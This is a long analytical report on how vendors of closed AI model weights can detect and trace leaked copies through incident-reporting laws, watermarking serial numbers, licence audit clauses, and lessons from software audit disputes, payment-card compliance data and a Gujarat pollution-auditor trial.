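In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. A code of practice gives more detail for the developers that sign it. A customer's duty to report comes from its contract. Mistral AI requires customers to report such incidents within 48 hours so that it can inform the authorities. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, found the clause still in place in September 2026.

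| Source of the duty | Who reports | Which incidents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Weight theft that causes death or bodily injury, and some other serious incidents | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, to a state office | Much the same | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
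| Mistral AI's contract terms | The customer, to Mistral AI | Serious incidents, as the applicable AI law defines them, involving a systemic-risk model | 48 hours after becoming aware |

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California shortens its deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The California definition covers the weights of a frontier model wherever they are stored, so it would include a copy taken from a bank's data centre. The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the bank waited 60 days before telling the vendor, the vendor could report to the state as late as day 75 and still meet its deadline.

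The miqu leak would not have counted. There was no reported injury, and the model was almost certainly too small. Engineers estimate training at about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations only after some 238 trillion tokens, far more than developers were using in 2023:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 238 trillion

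SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer, but it doesn't define "unreleased". A vendor could argue that it has released a model once paying customers have it, and a regulator could answer that the public still can't download the weights. If the vendor is right, the published plan need not cover customers' copies.

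California also lets members of the public report incidents, and New York will do so under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). A bank could therefore report a serious leak to California directly, though Mistral AI's terms forbid customers from reporting serious incidents with its products to an authority unless the law requires it. Outsiders would learn little from these reports because California exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

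### How a watermark identifies a customer

A vendor may not be told of a leak, so it needs a way to trace a copy that turns up. Among the licences compared so far, only Mistral AI's partner-served terms mention watermarking. A customer with access to the weights acknowledges that Mistral AI uses measures "such as watermarking" to make each model traceable. These measures do not give Mistral AI access to the customer's copy or data, so it has to find a suspect copy by other means and test it. The terms do not specify whether each customer gets a different mark.

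Cohere's agreement doesn't mention watermarks, but Cohere may build in measures to "verify or prevent" unauthorised use, which is broad enough to include them.

One possible method, though neither company describes its own in these terms, is to hide a serial number in the weights. Suppose the vendor gives each customer a number with 32 digits, each 0 or 1. It picks a million of the model's weights and divides them into 32 groups of 31,250, one for each digit. It randomly assigns a plus or a minus to every weight and keeps the list secret. If a group's digit is 1, the vendor slightly raises the weights with a plus and lowers those with a minus. If the digit is 0, it does the opposite. Each change might be 0.0001 on a weight of about 0.02, which should barely affect how the model behaves.

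To test a suspect file, the vendor subtracts its own unmarked weights from it. In each group, the vendor reverses the sign of the differences that have a minus on the secret list, then averages all the differences. A marked copy gives an average of +0.0001 for each digit 1 and −0.0001 for each digit 0. With an unrelated model, each average is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The mark can survive a good deal of accidental damage because changes unrelated to the secret list mostly cancel out. Suppose that someone quantises the model and the rounding shifts each weight by about 10 units, ten times the size of the mark. The typical error in a group's average is then only 0.06 units:

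10 ÷ √31,250 ≈ 0.06

The same calculation works for fine-tuning (training the model further on new data) and merging (here, averaging its weights with those of a similar model). A 50–50 merge also halves the mark.

| What happened to the copy | Assumed unrelated change per weight | Size of the remaining mark | Typical error in a group's average | Wrong digits out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 10 units | 1 unit | 0.06 units | Almost certainly none |
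| Fine-tuning | 20 units | 1 unit | 0.11 units | Almost certainly none |
| 50–50 merge | 50 units | 0.5 units | 0.28 units | About 1 |

The assumed changes are illustrative and were not measured on real models. A vendor would have to measure them on its own model, and long retraining could move the weights much further. The table also covers only damage that isn't aimed at the watermark. Deliberate erasure is a harder case, and the partner-served terms only forbid customers to circumvent security mechanisms.

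The miqu leak is only weak evidence that watermarks survive quantisation. Mensch called the leaked copy quantised and watermarked, but he didn't say whether Mistral AI had found the mark in the uploaded files or just knew that it had marked that customer's copy. It is also unclear whether Mistral AI or the employee quantised the model.

This method requires the suspect file. If a thief keeps the weights private and sells access through a website, the vendor can only send questions and read the answers. It would need a different mark, such as unusual replies that each customer's copy is trained to give to a few secret questions. Fine-tuning may weaken those replies, and the website's operator may filter them out. The vendor could also look for a fingerprint it did not insert, such as the model's characteristic mistakes. But customers who received identical weights would have the same fingerprint,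 so this would identify the model but not the customer.

### How often the test would accuse the wrong customer

An unrelated model has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching a particular 32-digit serial number exactly. That sounds safe, but a vendor may run the test many times. If it has 200 customers and checks 100,000 models on public websites, it makes 20 million comparisons. The chance of at least one false match is then about 0.5%:

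20 million ÷ 4.3 billion ≈ 0.5%

To recognise damaged copies as well, the vendor has to accept a few wrong digits. Accepting up to three errors makes an unrelated model 5,489 times as likely to match a given serial number, because 5,489 possible numbers differ from it in at most three places. The vendor should then expect about 26 false matches in its search, and could accuse a bank over a model that has nothing to do with the bank.

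A longer serial number solves this. With 128 digits and up to 12 errors allowed, the chance of any false match in the same search falls below one in a hundred trillion. The vendor has to mark four million weights instead of one million, which is still a tiny part of a 70-billion-parameter model.

These odds hold only if the vendor drew up the secret lists before it saw the suspect file. A vendor that wrote them afterwards could make them match any customer. To rule this out, the vendor could deposit a sealed copy of the lists and serial numbers with an independent party before delivery. Without such a record, an accused customer could argue that the vendor wrote the lists to fit the accusation.

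### What happens if customers combine their copies

If two customers average their copies, the digits on which their serial numbers agree stay readable and the rest cancel out. With random 128-digit binary numbers, about 64 digits stay readable. A third customer has a one in 18 quintillion chance of matching all 64, so the vendor can still identify the two who took part.

Larger groups are harder to trace. If five customers combine their copies, all five serial numbers agree on only about eight digits. An innocent customer matches all eight with a probability of one in 256, so the vendor should expect an average of 0.76 innocent matches among the other 195 customers. The vendor can use longer numbers, or codes designed so that a combined copy can still be traced to at least one contributor, but it has to decide in advance how large a group to guard against.

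A hacker who breaks into several customers' systems, or a contractor that runs servers for several customers, is a more realistic risk than five banks conspiring to steal a model. After a theft by such a hacker or through such a contractor, the mark would identify customers that had never cooperated and might not know that they had lost anything.

### What a match proves

A reliable match proves that the leaked model came from the copy the vendor marked for a particular customer, but it doesn't show who leaked it. It could have been one of the customer's engineers, a contractor, a hacker, or someone at the vendor who had access to the marked file before delivery. Mistral AI could not have learned from the watermark alone that an over-enthusiastic employee was responsible for the miqu leak.

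If the vendor sends one marked file to a reseller that passes it on to 50 clients, the mark identifies only the reseller. To trace a leak past the reseller, the vendor needs to mark a separate copy for each client, and do so again for every update. It also needs to record which copy went to whom, since a delivery mix-up could lead it to accuse the wrong client.

Marking each update separately helps the vendor date a leak. If the leaked copy has the mark of an update delivered in March, the leak happened no earlier than March. The vendor could narrow the search further by separately marking the copy on each of a customer's machines. But when many people have access to the same copy, the vendor still depends on the customer's logs, if the customer kept any, to find out who took it.

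## What can an on-site audit establish about copied weights?

An audit right lets the vendor inspect a customer's records, computers or premises to check that the customer is keeping to the licence. It is probably the vendor's best chance of finding a stray copy before it turns up in public, and of seeing the logs that might show who made it. A good auditor can find extra copies on the machines they search, as well as old accounts and missing records. But an auditor cannot rule out that someone has taken the weights elsewhere, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

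### What the audit clauses allow

The audit clause in Mistral AI's terms for customer infrastructure differs from the one in its partner-served terms almost as much as both differ from Cohere's.

| | Mistral AI, customer infrastructure | Mistral AI, through a reseller | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ten business days | 30 business days | Ten days |
| Frequency | At most once a year | At most once a year | No limit stated |
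| Auditor | Mistral AI or a third party it chooses | An outside company that Mistral AI chooses, with no competing interests and a duty of confidentiality | Cohere, the reseller or an independent auditor that Cohere chooses |
| Access | Premises, computer systems and documents | The same, without undue disruption | Reasonable assistance and information, in business hours |
| Scope | The whole agreement | The licence and end-of-contract sections | Use of the products, to check compliance with the agreement |
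| Cost | Mistral AI pays, unless the findings indicate a breach | The same | Not stated |
| Duration | The contract plus one year | The contract plus one year | The contract plus one year |

Notice of 10 business days gives the customer two weeks before an audit, and 30 gives it about six. The customer needs some of that time to find documents and free up staff, but an engineer with a forbidden copy on a laptop could delete it in about a minute. The vendor is safer once that copy is gone, but it won't learn that the copy existed or whether the engineer gave it to anyone first.

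The reseller clause lets Mistral AI audit only customers that buy the model through a reseller and run it on their own infrastructure. The same terms also cover customers that get a model from a cloud company to run on their own infrastructure, but give Mistral AI no right to audit them, even if they have the same file. Mistral AI may rely on its contract with the cloud company instead.

Cohere's terms are vaguer about access. They let Cohere "inspect and audit" during business hours, which suggests a visit, but they only require the client to provide reasonable assistance and information. A client could argue that documents and a video call are enough. Cohere can also have the reseller do the audit. After a suspected leak, Cohere would do better to send someone else, because a reseller wants to keep its customer and may have handled the weights itself.

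Google applies the "Reporting Verification" clause in the customer's main agreement to all the security duties in its air-gapped terms. Anyone checking those duties would have more to examine than an auditor from Mistral AI or Cohere, because Google requires the customer to keep access logs and custody records. OpenAI's section on Licensed Materials includes no audit right.

Both Mistral AI clauses make the customer pay for the whole audit if the findings indicate a breach, even a minor one. If an audit under the customer-infrastructure terms cost €60,000 and found only that a report was late, the customer would seem to owe €60,000. A careful customer would ask for a threshold for how serious a breach must be before they have to pay.

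### Usage reports answer a different question

Vendors also ask for usage reports so that customers pay the right fee. Mistral AI's template requires a quarterly count of seats, pages or nodes (machines) if the subscription limits them. Cohere wants a report on each installed instance, using Cohere's form. The fee for Cohere's North may depend on the number of users or on how many tokens the system processes per minute.

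Usage counts do not include a copy that an outsider runs in a private data centre. A bank that pays for 500 seats and truthfully reports 480 in use would report the same number if an administrator had sold the weights the week before. In a custody check, the auditor looks for copies of the weights and identifies who could have opened them.

If the customer itself starts running an unlicensed copy, its reported usage might drop for no clear business reason. Such a drop might justify an audit, though the staff may simply have stopped using the product.

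Mistral AI's remedies after an audit also suit underpayment better than copying. The company can collect the fees that the customer should have paid, through the reseller if there is one, or order the customer to destroy unauthorised copies. Unlike an extra seat, a copy on an engineer's laptop has no obvious price, and the customer can destroy only the copies it can find.

### Does a licence audit reach the security duty?

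Under the partner-served terms, Mistral AI may audit compliance with section 2.1, which grants the licence, and section 7.5, which covers the end of the contract. The duty to protect the weights is in section 2.5, which the audit clause doesn't list. A licensee, such as a bank, could therefore refuse to show the auditor its security records.

Mistral AI has a decent answer. Section 2.1 lets the customer use the products "only in compliance with these Terms", which include section 2.5. If the bank leaves the weights on an open network drive, it is using the model outside its licence, and Mistral AI may audit the licence. The clause also helps Mistral AI by requiring the customer to give access so that Mistral AI can assess compliance with "this Agreement", and by providing remedies for unauthorised use of confidential information, which includes the weights.

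The bank would reply that a drafter who meant every section would not list only two. Mistral AI's customer-infrastructure clause covers the whole agreement, so the company knows how to write a broad clause. Mistral AI could explain that section 2.1 covers everything while the licence lasts, and that it had to add section 7.5 for the period afterwards. That would make the list complete, but referring to the whole agreement would have been simpler.

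French law governs the terms, or California law if the customer is in the United States. Courts commonly interpret an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it, so the bank probably has the better argument. Mistral AI could remove the ambiguity by adding "2.5" to the clause.

Even on the narrow reading, the auditor may search for copies outside the agreed infrastructure, because the licence covers use only there. But Mistral AI would lose the right to examine how well the bank guards the licensed copy.

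### What customers have refused

No dispute over an audit of closed weights seems to have become public, so the nearest evidence comes from business software. CIO's *What does an Oracle audit look like* reports that Oracle, the database company, began reviewing how the confectionery maker Mars used its products in September 2014. The contract let Oracle "audit Client's use of the Programs". Computer Weekly's *Mars court filings reveal extent of Oracle licence probe* reports that Mars handed over 233,089 pages of documents between 13 May and 2 September 2015.

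Oracle also wanted information about servers without Oracle software. Mars used VMware, which runs several virtual computers on one physical machine and can move them between machines, so an Oracle program could in theory end up on any of the machines. Mars refused because it considered those servers irrelevant to its use of Oracle's programs. Oracle then sent breach notices threatening to end the licence in 30 days, and Mars sued in San Francisco to limit the audit. On 16 December 2015 the companies agreed to drop the case, so no court decided who was right.

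Mondaq's *More analysis of the Mars vs Oracle case* quotes the audit clause, but it is advice for Oracle's customers and takes Mars's side. The argument has continued over Java, another Oracle product. Mondaq's *Oracle's newest Java audit demand* describes requests for data on a customer's whole virtual environment, including machines that run no Oracle software.

For a vendor of closed weights, the machines that don't run the model may be the most important ones to search. The bank's main server is supposed to have a copy, but a stolen copy could sit on a laptop or an ordinary file server for months without anyone running it. Cohere's clause covers the client's "use" of its products, as Oracle's did, so a client could give the same reason as Mars for refusing to let the auditor search those machines. Cohere has a stronger case than Oracle had, because its clause provides for audits to check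 compliance with the agreement, which requires the client to keep the products confidential. A vendor could avoid the argument by stating in the licence that the auditor may look for copies on any system able to store one.

Nike had a similar dispute with Quest Software, which makes database tools. Quest's *Complaint* (2018) describes a 2001 licence that let Quest review how Nike had deployed the software. After a review in January 2017, Quest alleged that Nike had installed far more than it had paid for and had unlocked some programs with pirated keys. According to Quest, entering a pirated key leaves a file path on the computer that an auditor can find later. Nike denied using pirated keys.

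Gibbons (2018) reports in *Nike hit back at Quest* that Quest demanded $15.6 million, while Nike calculated that it owed $348,665. Part of the difference came from scripts that Nike had let Quest and the accounting firm Deloitte run on its systems. Nike complained that the scripts counted everyone who could access a server with Quest software on it, including security staff who had no need to use the software. Gibbons later explained that the next court documents were confidential, and he assumes the companies settled.

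Nike had a fair point about fees, since someone who never runs a program isn't obviously a user. A custody auditor would still want a list of everyone who can open the file of weights, because they could copy it even without running the model. The customer could agree to supply that list on condition that the vendor doesn't use it to calculate a bill.

Nike also argued that the audit clause limited Quest to collecting unpaid fees. Mistral AI's customer-infrastructure terms rule out this argument by expressly keeping Mistral's other remedies. The partner-served clause has no such sentence, so a reseller's customer could try Nike's argument, but it would have to explain why the same terms leave the customer's liability for breaches of confidentiality uncapped.

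Gibbons advises customers to check an auditor's scripts, run them themselves and review the results before handing anything over. Meeting materials from the Idaho State Bar (2020) describe a client that kept tighter control when the accounting firm KPMG audited its use of TIBCO software. The client rejected KPMG's automated scripts for security reasons. It searched its own systems with KPMG's keywords, reported software that this search didn't cover, and completed an inventory only for machines where TIBCO software was "running". This may be enough for counting licences, but in a search for copied weights, the suspected customer would be doing the searching, and the inventory would leave out machines where the copy was idle.

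### An audit at the bank

Suppose a vendor sends an auditor to the bank whose engineer copied a compressed 35 GB model to a company laptop. The bank cooperates, and no banking rule bars the auditor from any machine.

The auditor starts with a list of the copies that ought to exist. The vendor knows which files it delivered and when, and the licence may specify the machines. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026) offers a model contract that favours the customer, but even this contract allows installation only on the customer's "designated systems". By comparing the list with the machines, the auditor might find a forgotten test server or a standby copy that nobody reported. The comparison won't reveal a copy on a machine that the auditor doesn't examine, such as an engineer's laptop at a company that may have thousands of them.

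The auditor identifies a file by computing its hash, a short code derived from the file's entire contents. Identical files have the same hash, and for practical purposes different files never do, so a file whose hash matches that of the vendor's original is an exact copy, whatever its name. A mismatch proves very little, because changing a single weight changes the hash. The engineer's file is a quantised version, so its hash won't match the original's. Encrypting or splitting a file also changes the hash. The auditor could recognise the quantised version by comparing its numbers with the original's or by testing for a watermark, but would have to suspect the file first.

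Searching everything also takes time. If the bank stores two petabytes (two million GB) and the auditor's software reads 1 GB a second, hashing it all takes about 23 days:

2,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 23 days

The auditor would probably skip files smaller than 1 GB, and would then miss the 35 GB model if someone had cut it into 70 half-gigabyte files.

The access list shows who can open the weights today. The auditor can compare it with personnel records and spot a contractor who left in March but still has an account. The list doesn't show who opened the file or what they did with it, and the bank has had at least ten days to edit it. A history of changes to the list is more useful, since the bank would have to explain a burst of deletions just after the notice arrived. It might also show that an administrator granted themselves access for an hour one night.

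Backups can contain files that have since been deleted from the live machines. If an engineer at the licensee deleted a copy of the weights from a laptop when the audit notice arrived, last month's backup may still include it. Backup software usually keeps a catalogue of file names and sizes, so the auditor can look for large files without restoring everything. But the licensee may not back up its laptops, and the catalogue won't list files on a memory stick at somebody's home.

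Network logs can show how much data left the bank, when it left and where it went. A 35 GB transfer at night to an unfamiliar address would stand out, but the log wouldn't show what it contained if the sender encrypted it. The transfer would also be harder to spot if the bank sends terabytes to an off-site backup every week. If the bank records only traffic that leaves the building, the log would miss the engineer's copy, because the engineer copied the file to a laptop inside the bank and then carried the laptop home.

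The auditor would therefore need the server's own record of who read the file. The copying is easy to miss there too, because a server reads the whole file each time it starts the model. Eight servers that restart once a week produce 416 full reads a year, and the engineer's copying adds only one more. The administrators who can copy the weights may also be able to edit this record. The record is much better evidence if the bank immediately sends each entry to a separate system that they can't change.

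Interviews may be the most likely way to find this laptop. The engineer meant no harm, and might mention testing at home if the auditor asked how the team tries out a new version. In the TIBCO audit, KPMG's interviews included the client's software asset manager and a hardware administrator. A custody auditor should also talk to the engineers and the night shift, who know which shortcuts people take. Someone who sold the weights will lie, and a colleague may stay silent to protect a friend's job. Interviews can show the auditor where to look, but the auditor will usually still need the file or a log entry to prove that someone made a copy.

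### How often would an audit catch the copying?

Even with full access, an auditor can review only the records that still exist. Suppose that the vendor audits once a year, the bank keeps its logs for 90 days, and someone is equally likely to copy the weights on any day. Suppose also that a reviewer who has the right log recognises the copying half the time, a figure chosen for illustration rather than measured. The audit then catches about 12% of copying events:

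90 ÷ 365 × 0.5 ≈ 12%

In three cases out of four, the bank has deleted the relevant log before the auditor arrives. A thief who knows the timetable can ensure that this happens. If the auditor comes every June, the thief can copy the weights in July, and the bank will delete the logs by the end of October, before the next audit.

The table compares this arrangement with some alternatives, still assuming that the reviewer has an even chance of recognising the copying. For unannounced visits, it also assumes that the vendor decides at random each morning whether to visit that day, so the thief can't use a recent visit to predict the next one.

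| Arrangement | Copying events that a reviewer could still find in the logs | Caught, if the copying happens on a random day | Caught, if the thief plans around known audit dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit a year, 90 days of logs | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| One audit a year, a full year of logs | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Four evenly spaced audits a year, 90 days of logs | 99% | 49% | 0% |
| Unannounced visits, one a year on average, 90 days of logs | 22% | 11% | 11% |
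| Unannounced visits, four a year on average, 90 days of logs | 63% | 31% | 31% |
| Continuous reporting | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Keeping the logs for a full year is probably the cheapest improvement. It quadruples the share of events that the audit catches and requires no extra visits.

Unannounced visits do not raise the average chance of detection if logs are kept for only 90 days, but they make it harder to plan a theft around the audit. They also give staff no time to destroy evidence. The table's 12% for an ordinary yearly audit is based on the assumption that nobody uses the notice period to destroy evidence. If half the culprits did, the figure would fall to about 6%.

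With continuous reporting, the bank sends its logs to the vendor or an outside monitor as it produces them. The vendor still recognises only half the events in this example, but it finds out much sooner. If it reviews the logs once a year, it learns about the copying six months late on average, whereas the miqu files were beyond anyone's control in about three days.

A bank might resist continuous reporting because the logs could reveal who uses the model and when. Some monitoring may still be acceptable, since even a contract that Bridge and colleagues wrote for customers forbids the customer to disable the vendor's usage monitoring. Continuous reporting also needs a network connection. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google had made an air-gapped version of its Gemini models generally available. At an air-gapped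 site, someone would have to carry the logs out or review them inside.

A clean audit should change the vendor's mind only slightly. Suppose that the vendor sees a 10% chance that someone at the bank copied the weights during the year. If the yearly audit catches 12% of such events and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 8.9%:

(10% × 88%) ÷ (10% × 88% + 90%) ≈ 8.9%

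With a full year of logs, a clean result would lower it to 5.3%. The auditor can truthfully report finding no unauthorised copies on the machines they searched, but this would not establish that no such copies exist.

The published clauses allow few of these improvements. Mistral AI may audit only once a year and must give notice. Cohere must also give notice, but it has no yearly limit, so it could audit every quarter if it didn't unreasonably interfere with the customer's business. None of the three clauses requires the customer to keep logs for a set time or to preserve them after receiving notice.

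When a vendor orders an audit because it suspects a leak, a long notice period can let the evidence be deleted before the auditor arrives, unless the licence includes a duty to preserve logs. Suppose the bank deletes its logs after 90 days, and the vendor hears a rumour 50 days after the copying and sends notice the same day. Thirty business days is about 42 calendar days, so the auditor arrives on day 92, after the relevant log has been deleted. With ten business days' notice, the auditor arrives on day 64 and can still read it. The vendor could keep the longer notice period and avoid the problem by requiring the bank to stop deleting logs on the day the notice arrives.

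## How reliable have security audits been under comparable contracts?

Nobody appears to have published results from audits of licensed model weights, so the 50% chance of recognising a copying event assumed above can't be replaced with a measured rate, and the true rate could be far lower. The closest available evidence comes from the payment card industry, where shops and payment companies hold data that thieves want and accept security checks as a condition of handling it. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in India is less comparable, but it tested what happens when the company under inspection stops choosing and paying the inspector.

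### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of technical and operational rules for protecting card data. The February 2025 edition of Mastercard's *SPME Manual* requires every merchant, bank and service provider that stores, processes or transmits card data to comply. Banks that handle merchants' card payments must tell all but the smallest merchants what Mastercard requires and review their evidence of compliance. Mastercard can charge for non-compliance.

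Mastercard requires stricter checks of merchants that handle more transactions. Under its *Site data protection merchant levels*, a merchant with more than six million transactions a year needs an annual assessment that ends in a formal report, while one with between one and six million fills in a self-assessment questionnaire. Mastercard once planned to make these mid-sized merchants pay for an outside assessor, but later made the on-site visit optional, according to American Banker's *MasterCard Revises Level 2 Merchant PCI Measure*. Banks must follow either PCI DSS or ISO 27001, but Mastercard doesn't require them to prove it.

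A vendor of closed weights shouldn't copy these tiers. A shop that takes few card payments holds few card numbers, so a theft there does limited damage. But a small clinic that licenses a model holds the same weights as the largest bank, so a theft from the clinic could do as much damage as a theft from the bank.

Passing the annual assessment is also weak evidence of compliance during the rest of the year. According to an earlier Verizon report, quoted by Digital Transactions, a pass proves only that the company could show compliance "at that moment" for the sites and systems that the assessor sampled. Verizon, which sells these assessments, can measure whether compliance lasts because it also inspects organisations several months before their next annual check, and nearly all of them have passed before.

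Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* found that 14.3% of organisations had every required control in place at the interim check in 2023, down from 55.4% in 2016 and 43.4% in 2020. Roughly six in seven organisations, nearly all of which had passed an earlier assessment, had let at least one control lapse.

The reported fall in full compliance since 2020 may be larger than the real one. Verizon suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard took up time in 2023, and the percentages for that year are consistent with a sample of only about 63 organisations. In 2018, Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported that Verizon was adding about 400 assessments a year to its database. The organisations are Verizon's clients, not a random sample, and Verizon can sell consulting to those that fail. But even in the best year, more than four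 in ten fell short of full compliance.

The same organisations were missing only 4.5% of their controls on average. Both figures can be true because full compliance means keeping every item on a long list. If each control had a 95.5% chance of being in place, independently of the others, a list of 42 would be enough to produce Verizon's result:

0.955^42 ≈ 14%

With ten controls, the share would be 63%. Real lapses tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a vendor can't compare pass rates between a short licence and a long one. It also supports the customer's lawyer who objects to Google's right to suspend service for any breach of its security section, because most customers would probably breach it sooner or later.

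Which controls lapse matters more for weights. Verizon's figures for 2023 vary widely across the parts of the standard that a custody auditor would care about.

| What the standard requires | Organisations with all of it in place | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to those who need it | 87.3% | 3.4% |
| Restricting physical access | 85.7% | 2.3% |
| Keeping an inventory of systems | 72.3% | 25.4% |
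| Logging and monitoring access | 60.3% | 5.4% |
| Testing security regularly | 47.6% | 9.1% |

Organisations were better at restricting access than at monitoring it or keeping track of their equipment. These weaknesses make copied weights harder to find, because the search depends on both a list of machines and a record of who read the file. If banks look after licensed models as these organisations look after card data, auditors will often find access restricted but records incomplete.

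The Mastercard manual also covers an arrangement closer to a weights licence, in which Mastercard places its own network devices in the buildings of banks and their agents. The bank must be able to show Mastercard that it protects the devices. It must check visitors' identity documents or escort the visitors, and keep audit reports on each device for at least a year. A vendor that wants a bank to keep logs for a year could point out that the bank probably already keeps records that long for Mastercard.

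### A company that passed and was robbed

Heartland Payment Systems was the sixth-largest processor of its kind in the United States in 2007 by value of card purchases. According to its 2008 annual report (*Form 10-K*), an outside assessor had confirmed its compliance every year since the standard began, most recently in April 2008. During 2008, criminals installed software on its systems that collected card numbers as payments passed through.

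No audit uncovered the theft. In late October 2008, Visa warned Heartland about suspected fraud on cards that customers had recently used at shops Heartland served. Heartland hired several forensic auditors, but it still took about eleven weeks, until 13 January 2009, to find the malicious software.

It isn't clear how far the assessor was to blame. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009), a law firm's note, accepts that Heartland was compliant in April and fell out of compliance later. Visa investigated and concluded that Heartland had broken Visa's rules. Heartland pointed out that the thieves took unencrypted data in transit, which industry guidelines did not require it to encrypt.

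Each account suggests a different change to a weights licence. If Heartland's security lapsed after April, the vendor needs more frequent checks. If the assessor missed something, the vendor needs a better assessor. But if the standard left the data exposed, even a perfect assessor would have passed Heartland, and the vendor should focus on improving the list of duties. A licence that protects the stored file but not the decrypted copy in memory would have the same flaw.

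Passing the audit didn't protect Heartland from the consequences of the breach. Visa removed it from the published list of compliant companies and planned two years of probation. Visa also said it would seek to fine the banks that sponsored Heartland, and those banks could then try to recover the money from Heartland. Heartland was back on the list in May 2009, and in January 2010 it agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards (Visa, 2010). A vendor would want the same principle in its licence, so that a customer can't use an earlier clean audit as a defence to a claim over a leak.

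The Heartland theft was easier to detect and contain than a theft of weights would be. A thief has to use stolen cards, which leads cardholders to complain, and the card company can then trace the complaints to the processor that the affected cards have in common. Someone running a stolen model on private computers produces no such complaints. Banks can also cancel and replace stolen card numbers, but a vendor can't cancel a file. Heartland's forensic auditors also knew roughly what they were looking for, while a custody auditor on a routine visit has no tip to follow and far less than eleven weeks to search.

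### The Gujarat trial

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how strongly assessors elsewhere are tempted to go easy on the companies that pay them. The card figures don't show whether card assessors do this.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's regulator that tested a different arrangement at 473 plants. The experiment randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new arrangement and left the others under the old rules. The table compares both arrangements with Mistral AI's terms for customers that run its models on their own machines.

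| | Ordinary audit in Gujarat | New arrangement | Mistral AI's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | Mistral AI |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees at first | Mistral AI, unless the findings indicate a breach |
| Second check | Very little | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings | None stated |
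| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | None stated |

For the second check, staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran these checks at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

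The old system was badly corrupted. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of plants exceeded it in repeat readings. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of readings.

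Low fees help explain this. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost around 40,000 rupees, well above what plants usually paid. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and instead wrote down numbers that would cause no trouble.

The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Better auditors don't seem to be the reason, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where they had been assigned at random.

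Gujarat's existing safeguards did not stop false audit reports while plants could still choose their next auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. Mastercard's manual also recommends rotating assessors, but on this evidence rotation alone is unlikely to achieve much.

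Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

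The improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants the regulator punished most severely. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were a closure notice or an order to cut off the plant's power. For plants less than 50% over the limit, fewer than 10% were. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. A vendor that never acts on audit findings, perhaps because the customer is too valuable to offend, should expect accurate reports but little extra care from the customer.

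### Repeating a check on weights

Parts of a custody audit can be repeated, just as a pollution reading can be repeated ten days later because the chimney is still smoking. A second auditor can recount the copies on the server, check whether a former contractor's account is still open, and test whether the bank keeps its logs for as long as it claims. If the two auditors disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake or covered something up.

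Auditors cannot observe copying that has already happened, so a second auditor has to work from the same logs as the first. If the logs did not record an engineer copying the weights, both auditors will miss it and agree with each other. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about the bank's controls, but it does little to show that nobody has taken the weights.

Testing the auditor may be a way round this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which the person who commissions an inspection secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A vendor could do this with the consent of the bank's management. For example, a month before the audit, the bank's head of security could copy a harmless file as large as the model from the model's server to a laptop. If the auditor's report doesn't mention the copy, the vendor has some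 evidence that the auditor is unreliable.

Repeating the exercise enough times would replace the assumed 50% detection rate with a measured one, but 20 decoys would give only a rough estimate. If auditors found ten of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The result would also apply only to the kinds of copying that someone had thought to stage, and a careful thief might hide copies better than the head of security.

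### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The Gujarat results are fairly clear evidence that the customer should not choose the auditor and negotiate the fee. Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from the random assignment of auditors, the fixed fee or the repeat readings. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but they had no randomised comparison for that change.

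Mistral AI and Cohere avoid the worst arrangement because neither lets the customer choose its own auditor. This is unusual, since in every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the company being audited hired the auditor directly.

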